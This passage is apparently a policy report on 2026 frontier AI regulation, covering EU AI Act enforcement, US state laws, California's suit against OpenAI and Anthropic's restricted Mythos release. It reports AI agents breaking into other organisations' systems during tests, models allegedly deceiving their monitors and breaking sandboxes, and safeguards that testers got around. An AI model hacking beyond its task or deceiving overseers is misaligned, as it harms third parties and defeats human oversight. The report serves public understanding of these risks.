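The Commission's position is therefore strongest when a developer also sells the model in Europe, since the Code's duties then continue throughout the model's life, and weakest when the company has only tested the model. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Lawyers quoted in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) think the research exclusion exempts such testing from the Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raised doubts about whether the Act applies.

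### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to correct a problem (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

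Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If so, it has a stronger power than the British and American institutes, which need the developer's consent. But the research exclusion makes it uncertain whether this power covers a model that has not yet reached the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also explains that the AI Office gathers information first and can escalate to its own tests if that information is insufficient.

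A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office also runs a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about undocumented internal use.

The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information to developers of the most advanced models in late August 2026. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The Office sent a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably the better source because his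 firm represents developers before the Office.

According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the two companies had told the Commission about their main hacking incidents before announcing them. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

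Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports but that these had not given the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days, or within two if the attack seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The count starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's role, so poor monitoring can delay a report without breaching the deadline.

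In October, Euronews called the Commission's work an investigation. On 9 November, Virkkunen described it more cautiously, saying that the Commission requests information first and can also open investigations. Later that month, Uuk reported that campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament had urged the Commission in an open letter to move on to evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for the means to verify them.

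The Commission has reasons to go slowly. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, especially when the law's reach is disputed. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By her estimate, the Commission still had until early February 2027.

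### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU negotiated with Anthropic for access to test Mythos, the company's hacking model. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 and, after lobbying from the EU, offered access in late May to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the talks on 1 June, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*.

The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms. According to Mediafax, one issue was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. An American order restricting foreign access to Mythos also complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

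Britain had tested the original Mythos before its release, although no law backed its request. This suggests that a trusted institute can help a government get early access more than a statute can. But the comparison is not a fair test of the AI Act, because the Commission's powers began only in August and ENISA does not enforce the Act. ENISA also wanted the model partly to strengthen Europe's defences, and the Act does not entitle governments to use models for that purpose.

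### Whether the rules delay European launches

Developers have long warned that Europeans will get new models late. Kaplan said the Code would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Google signed the Code but shared some of this concern.

The timetable only partly supports the objection. A developer must finish its framework two weeks before release, but it can reuse the framework for later models. It can release a model before the AI Office reads the Model Report, and the 15-day extension is meant to keep paperwork from delaying a launch. The risk assessment takes more work, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do much of it for every major model. A smaller company without a safety team would find the assessment harder, although the Code lets such companies submit less detailed reports.

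One rule could repeatedly delay releases in Europe. If a developer makes a change that seriously weakens its case for the model's safety, such as adding powerful new tools, it must redo the full assessment before offering the change there. A company that updates its models every few weeks might find it easiest to launch in the United States first and delay the European release. Companies might also delay because nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will judge an assessment.

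Well-known delays are weak evidence against the AI Act. Meta held back its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 over a dispute about privacy law, and Apple postponed its AI features that year, citing competition law. Both happened before the Act's duties on models applied. The wait for Mythos is also weak evidence, because Anthropic was restricting access everywhere and the American government had intervened. ENISA was testing OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A fairer test would compare the lag between American and European releases for models released before and after August 2025, leaving out delays that developers blamed on privacy or competition law.

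## California, New York and Illinois legislate, 2024 to 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so the binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California legislated first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. Like the EU, all three states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they give officials much weaker powers than the EU's AI Office has.

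### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. It would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, to get an independent audit every year. The attorney general could have sought a court order to enforce these duties.

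Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

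Newsom then convened a working group to design a different policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's work, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, so his first objection also applies to it, but it dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model and the shutdown requirement. One draft still required annual audits from 2030, a date the Assembly committee said would give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final act left the audits out. Signing SB 53 was not necessarily inconsistent with the veto, because a badly drawn threshold does less damage when crossing it only triggers disclosure.

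### What SB 53 requires

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine would count. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. The largest Chinese models were still well below the threshold in October 2026.

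Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

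A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from internal use. Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

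To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. This covers releasing open weights. It also covers giving a model to a few approved companies, which is less clear under the EU's definition. Giving testers access does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use is not deployment either, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

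SB 53 therefore lets the state enforce a company's voluntary policy. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the act sets no minimum standard for the promise. A company can adopt a weak framework, or weaken a strong one as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the act had been in force in 2024, the state could have penalised Anthropic for missing its own testing deadline, but could not have stopped the company from replacing the deadline with a longer one.

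The rules on incidents are also narrower than they may seem. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
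- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list leaves out thefts of weights that hurt nobody. Early reports of these thefts would be the most useful, because officials could still warn likely targets before anyone misused the model.

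The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

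SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty. For any company large enough to face one, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty matters mainly because a public lawsuit would embarrass the company and force it to answer questions.

### New York shortens the deadline

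New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed an amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original with text close to California's and will take effect on 1 January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

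New York uses the same thresholds for compute, revenue and catastrophic risk as SB 53, and it requires developers to publish the same things before or at deployment. The main difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, it must report imminent danger to life within 24 hours. Another difference is that a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

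The amended act has no whistleblower protection. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, with power to write further rules on reporting and publication. This power may prove more important than the 72-hour deadline, because the office can add a reporting requirement itself, while California's legislature has to amend SB 53 to ask for new kinds of information. California's technology department will, however, recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

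### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on frameworks and audits take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits. A large developer must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

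According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which is a different question from whether a model is safe. A summary of the findings and a redacted report then go to the public, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

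Even so, an audit would fill a large gap in the California and New York laws. Officials in those states mostly see what the developer chooses to write down, so they may never learn that a company skipped a test its framework required. An auditor with access to internal records could discover the omission. But an annual audit may take place months after a launch, and a developer can release several models between audits.

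| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

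Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* are the sources for the Illinois figures on incidents and penalties. Both describe the bill as the legislature passed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability and its effect on open-source work. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine also credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring one.

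### California regulates the auditors

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains in detail.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in California to register before selling or carrying out an audit of an AI developer's compliance with state law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

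SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above this. The state will approve "independent verification organisations", which an Assembly committee's analysis describes as effectively "super-auditors" who can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. According to Mondaq, under one of the two laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, which gives developers a reason to volunteer. It also gives them a reason to look for a lenient auditor, so it matters a great deal how strictly the state approves and supervises these organisations.

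Illinois will require audits a year before California's register becomes compulsory, which makes the timetable awkward. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

### Whether a state can stop a release

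Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials stop a release. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its risk report when it launches a model, so officials may learn about the risks at the same time as customers. The attorney general can sue for a penalty afterwards if the report is missing or false, or if the launch breaks the developer's own framework.

New York's law comes closest to a licence in its wording. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But this is only a registration duty, because the office does not approve the statement, which covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts and contains nothing about the safety of any model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties. That adds up to $365,000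 a year, so a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford not to file.

The law firms' accounts of SB 315 don't mention a power to block a release in Illinois either, and SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors rather than models. A state that wants to stop a developer would have to persuade a court using laws that are not specific to AI, as California has begun trying to do.

### California sues OpenAI

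On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. The 31-page complaint followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which summarises the statement from Bonta's office, gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has tested the allegations.

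Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. His office describes the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". It says OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including alleged unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

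The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53, possibly because that act lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident also require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is closer to the allegations, since Bonta accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors, but the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta can sue under other laws instead, because SB 53 leaves them in force.

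OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. This could mean that the danger was hard to prevent, or that the whole industry took poor precautions, and a court may have to decide which. The steps Pusateri listed answer the request for new practices better than they answer the claim that OpenAI misled people before July.

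If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise part of a frontier developer's testing, which none of the new state laws provides for. But the case may take years, and OpenAI could release many models before a judgment.

### Washington tries to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

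President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely for fighting state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules the administration judged "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order does not itself repeal any of them, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a law.

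Pressure can still change or stop state legislation without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had decided suits by the Justice Department and xAI. Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, and the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

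The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them regulate its use. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would be much tougher than SB 53 on the companies it covers. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

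House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The proposal was still a discussion draft at the end of November. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would prevent states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

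On 19 November, Trahan proposed making this a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She has not released the full text, and it may be hard to say which law is more protective. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably survive and California's 15-day one would not. But it would be harder to compare a strict audit every two years with a lighter one every year.

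### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single rule say that national companies cannot follow dozens of different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states may define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on smaller businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

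This complaint is reasonable about AI law in general, but weak about frontier models so far. California and New York use the same thresholds and require nearly the same documents, and Illinois largely copied them. A developer can meet the strictest deadline everywhere. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts small businesses from most of the duties. A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government has classified information, specialist testers and authority over the whole country, while a state has to depend largely on what developers disclose.

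The argument for state action is that Congress may pass nothing. Newsom called for national regulation when he signed his September laws, and said later that month that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. States can also learn from one another, as New York did with its shorter deadline and Illinois with its audits. Fiefia said of the proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he told the same audience as Schruers that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of all three state laws. The two sides are therefore closer on frontier models than on AI in general. They disagree mostly about whether states should wait for Congress, and whether states may require more once it has acted.

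Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, state officials can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Whether Congress will provide one should become clearer in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. President Trump could also veto a version that leaves the stricter state laws in place.

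## Release to vetted users only, from April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. No law required Anthropic to keep the model from the public, and the company said its own safety framework did not require it either.

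The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

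Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general coding ability, so it would be hard to remove them without weakening that ability. The company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output.

According to the model's system card, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is consistent with the July 2026 version of the policy, which has no threshold for hacking. The decision therefore depended on management's judgement, and Anthropic could have reversed it without breaking the policy.

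### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic launched the programme with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws and run simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

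On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. They included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

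### What the partners found

Anthropic said that by 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners did much of the counting themselves. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

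In October, Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says this total came from only 33 reports, and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate could be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were also the most likely to report.

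Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, quoted the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
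| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Six outside security firms check some of the findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of them real, counting duplicates and bugs the maintainers will not fix. But Anthropic had sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked it to.

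About five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) examined the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that high. The partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws may also be inflated if they relied on Claude's ratings. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

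The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, which makes it difficult to rewrite a finding later. But outsiders cannot confirm today, from the hash alone, that the finding is real.

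### Three ways to restrict a model

Anthropic kept the whole model from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking and biology, and Mythos has the relevant ones lifted. (A US export-control order soon interrupted access to Fable 5.)

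Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic had written that it had yet to develop the strong and precise safeguards it needed. It may have finished them within the week, or it may have accepted less precision. A filter that blocks most cyber work can be strong even if it cannot tell a defender from an attacker.

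The November version, Fable 5.2, still blocks requests for exploit writing, penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) and most biology research. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

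OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with two levels of access under one name. The general release refuses advanced cyber requests, while approved testers can do more. OpenAI had earlier offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved users, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

| Design | What the public gets | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing | The model, for defensive work |
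| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable, with strict filters | Mythos, the same model with some filters lifted |
| GPT-6 Astra | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests | More of the model's cyber capabilities |

Anthropic's two products and OpenAI's two levels of access differ mostly in packaging. In both cases, someone who gets past the public version's filters may reach abilities meant for approved users. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Withholding the model avoids the risk of such bypasses, but it also denies people the model for work unrelated to hacking.

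On 6 October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by merging Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of the tiers in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten hacking challenges.

| Access | Who can get it | Result of 50 attempts |
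|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | None blocked, 34 succeeded |

The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for a few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and existing Glasswing members moved into it. Without any safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, almost exactly the Red Team rate. The test shows that the filters recognise open hacking requests, but it is weaker evidence of how well they recognise disguised ones.

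### The head-start argument

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving defenders "a head start". The argument depends on three premises:

1. Defenders receive access before attackers have anything as good.
2. Defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers catch up.
3. The restricted abilities do not leak in the meantime.

If all three hold, important software will be safer by the time criminals have an equally capable model. When Anthropic announced the programme, Simon Willison, a software developer outside it, accepted this reasoning. He thought the risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

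Some defenders got access first. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and according to Epoch AI's October figures, the best open-weight model had still not caught up with it. But the 150 organisations added on 2 June had access only a week before the public got Fable 5, although they kept an advantage in security work because of Fable's filters. Not every early use was defensive. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report from 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Countries that expect to be targets of those operations have little reason to regard the agency as a defender.

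The premise about repairs has the most evidence against it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of those reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. But even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched after more than five months. The true share would be lower if some of those 1,596 reports were duplicates or if Anthropic missed some patches.

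Human work causes most of the delay. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Companies can move faster with their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Yet Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches for the more than 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic found. The survey behind those figures was incomplete, and one patch can fix several flaws, but the gap is very large.

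Better models also keep finding more bugs. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Defenders who have fixed every bug one model can find may still be exposed through bugs the next model can find.

On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It began offering open-source projects free, regular scans and promised engineers and models to defenders of power, water and transport systems. More scanning could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, so the patches Anthropic also proposes may matter more than the scans.

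Discovering a flaw makes it more dangerous only if attackers learn of it before it is patched, so leaks matter. A thief could steal an approved user's account or the reports of unpatched flaws held by Anthropic, the outside firms and the maintainers. The access tiers limit what a thief could do with a stolen account. In Anthropic's test, the model rarely completed an attack through a Defense account, but through a Red Team account it did as well as a model with no safeguards. Red Team users therefore need a login that resists phishing. Anthropic normally retains data so that it can watch for misuse, but until a new storage arrangement is ready, it lets some organisations keep agreements under which it retains none. This presumably makes misuse harder to spot.

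Even if nobody steals anything, access restrictions cannot keep all knowledge of software flaws from attackers, because a published fix can lead them to the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

### Who is left out, and who chooses

Anthropic's early choices favoured organisations whose software many others use, which makes sense when places are scarce. But a small company can have its own software that nobody at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation will check. Security firms outside the programme also had to compete with partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had the model from the start.

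Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its main response was to expand its Cyber Verification Program in October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says each tier includes Anthropic's most capable models. Small security firms and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record.

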